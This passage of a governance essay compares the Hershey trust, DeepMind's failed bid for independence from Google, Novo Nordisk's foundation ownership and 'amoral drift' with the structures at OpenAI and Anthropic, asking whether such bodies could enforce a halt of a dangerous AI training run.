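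Hershey's share price jumped 25%, from $62.50 to $78.30, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007). The chewing gum maker Wrigley bid about $12 billion for Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised charities and was running for governor, sued to stop the sale. He argued that it could devastate an area where about 6,200 people worked for the company.

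A local judge issued a temporary injunction to delay any sale until the court had considered the economic and social effects, according to Education Week (2002). The trustees' lawyer then told an appeal court that Fisher was exceeding his authority, Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods* reported. About two months after announcing the sale, the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon it. They gave mainly financial reasons, but their spokesman conceded that they "had to be very mindful" of the injunction, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. The share price fell back to $65.

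Fisher succeeded partly because he only had to preserve the existing situation. A judge can block a sale without deciding how to run the company. An order to stop a training run would be similarly simple, and an attorney general could ask for one without first proving the whole case. But the Hershey trustees had announced their plan and invited bids. A developer does not have to announce a training run, so an attorney general might hear of a dangerous one only after it had finished.

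The case also shows that an outside enforcer can have priorities of his own. Fisher's argument was about jobs and taxes around Hershey, while the trust existed to educate children. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit might have the same concerns about a halt, which would be a reason to let the company continue. They could therefore intervene for or against a halt at OpenAI, while no such official supervises Anthropic's Trust.

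When the dispute was settled, the judge ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell its controlling stake, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. The trust still held most of the votes, so it could easily refuse deals proposed by others without a lawsuit. It blocked a combination with Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010, Fortune (2016) reports.

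### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders were worried about who would control very powerful AI, and they got Google to agree to an ethics board. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (2019), in the Economist's sister magazine 1843, the companies also signed an agreement giving an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members.

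The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reported that they had proposed a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

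Google won because DeepMind's founders wanted control they had already sold to it. Google also paid for DeepMind's computers and salaries, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have threatened to resign, which would have hurt Google, but it would have kept the technology and probably most of the researchers.

The timing of these arrangements matters more than their legal form. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before its investors arrived, and Anthropic's founders included plans for an outside body in their first large investment agreement. Both could make investors accept the arrangement as a condition of buying shares. DeepMind's founders had to ask an owner to give up control voluntarily after the technology had become more valuable, and the owner refused. A body that seeks more power after its company has taken in hundreds of billions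 of dollars would probably be refused too.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations own or control several large companies in northern Europe, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes, almost the same split as at Hershey in 2002. These are more successful examples than Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind, which could give the impression that such arrangements nearly always fail.

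Danish researchers have studied foundation-owned companies for decades. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of these companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

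These figures probably overstate the effect of the legal form. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has become successful, and successful companies are more likely to survive anyway. Foundation-controlled companies are also hard to take over, and a takeover can count as a death in this kind of data even if the business continues. Still, the lower debt would help in a halt, because a company that owes less can go longer without sales.

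*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies performed better financially when the foundation was more separate from the business it owned, for example by having different people on the two boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this distance lets a foundation's board judge managers as an owner would. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The study measured profits, not restraint, but a board too close to managers to judge weak sales would probably also have trouble judging a weak safety case.

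Novo Nordisk also shows how quickly a controlling foundation can replace a board. On 21 October 2025 the company announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave after they and the foundation could not agree on how much of the board to replace. On 14 November stockholders elected new directors, with the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chairman of the board. The change took 24 days, including the notice period for the stockholder meeting.

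The foundation wanted the company to respond faster after it had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. Because the foundation was pressing for more commercial urgency, investors had less reason to resist than they would have in a safety dispute. For a halt at OpenAI, the episode shows only that managers cannot keep control of the board for long if a foundation has the votes and its directors agree. It does not show that foundations are good at restraining companies.

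### Do mission companies drift towards profit?

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one way that companies lose their principles "amoral drift." Their *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) explains how it can happen even if most stockholders are decent people. Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 a share by dumping waste that does $15 a share of damage. If the stockholders voted on the dumping, enough of them might vote no to stop it. But suppose a bidder who plans to dump the waste offers everyone $5 a share more than the market price. A woman with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling, and she knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect whether the bid succeeds. Most stockholders reason the same way and sell, and the company ends up dumping the waste.

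*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that their unusual structures would not reliably withstand pressure for profit. Since then, OpenAI has removed the caps on its investors' returns, Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, and xAI's brief period as a benefit corporation has come to light. In all three cases, the people in charge changed the terms without a hostile bidder, so ordinary pressure from competition and investors may be enough to cause the drift.

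One reply is that the original mechanism depends on selling control, which the AI companies have made difficult. Nobody can buy the Trust's single share, because the trustees may not sell it. A bidder for OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval, no matter how many stockholders accepted the offer. These protections work well against takeovers, but they rely on the people who hold the special shares. Hershey's trustees tried to sell because they thought diversification would serve the school, and the OpenAI Foundation could likewise decide that money for medical research would serve humanity better than control.

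A second reply is that drift is not inevitable, since some foundation-owned companies have kept their ownership structure for generations. But their missions rarely conflict with selling the product. Novo Nordisk's foundation can pursue its aims by letting the company sell as much medicine as possible and giving the dividends to science. OpenAI's mission could require it to withhold its best product, and we cannot infer from the Danish figures how a foundation would behave then.

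Executives may also change direction because they sincerely come to believe that pausing alone would only help careless rivals. That weakens the moral case against them more than it weakens the prediction, because the company takes the profitable course either way.

### Which features helped?

The bodies that prevailed had the support of most of the votes or of a public official. The table compares them with the AI companies' bodies.

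| Body | Control over decisions | Outside enforcer | Money of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Could block products and marketing | None | No, the parent paid |
| Hershey's charitable trust | 77% of votes | Pennsylvania's attorney general | Yes |
| DeepMind's proposed board | Never took effect | None | No |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% of votes | Danish Business Authority | Yes |
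| OpenAI's safety committee | Can block releases; the Foundation appoints the company's directors | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The Foundation is rich, but the committee has no staff |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elects four of seven directors, one with a committee's consent | None; the company and large stockholders can sue | No known funds |

Four older cases are too few to prove which feature matters most, and the features tend to occur together. But the Ben & Jerry's case shows fairly clearly that a veto is weak without a right to enforce it. The Ben & Jerry's directors were not parties to the merger agreement. OpenAI's committee is in a stronger position because the Foundation could sue over its approval right. Anthropic's Trust owns its share directly, so it could presumably sue if the company ignored its right to elect directors.

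Independent funding is the easiest feature to add. Anthropic could put enough money in an account that only the trustees control to pay for lawyers, outside testers and a small staff for ten years. Even $200 million would be less than two days of its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's Foundation could fund its committee the same way from its own assets. Neither step would require a new share class or a stockholder vote, and the Trust and the committee would avoid the position of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had to ask its opponent for its budget.

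None of these bodies had to stop its company's main product. The Ben & Jerry's board only tried to end sales in one territory and later to publish political statements, and Unilever fought it for years. A halt at an AI company could cost its owners many times what Unilever paid for all of Ben & Jerry's, so they would have far more reason to resist. But researchers who think a model could kill people might support their board much more strongly than anyone supported the Ben & Jerry's board, because the ice cream company's managers had little personal reason to fear the outcome if their board lost.
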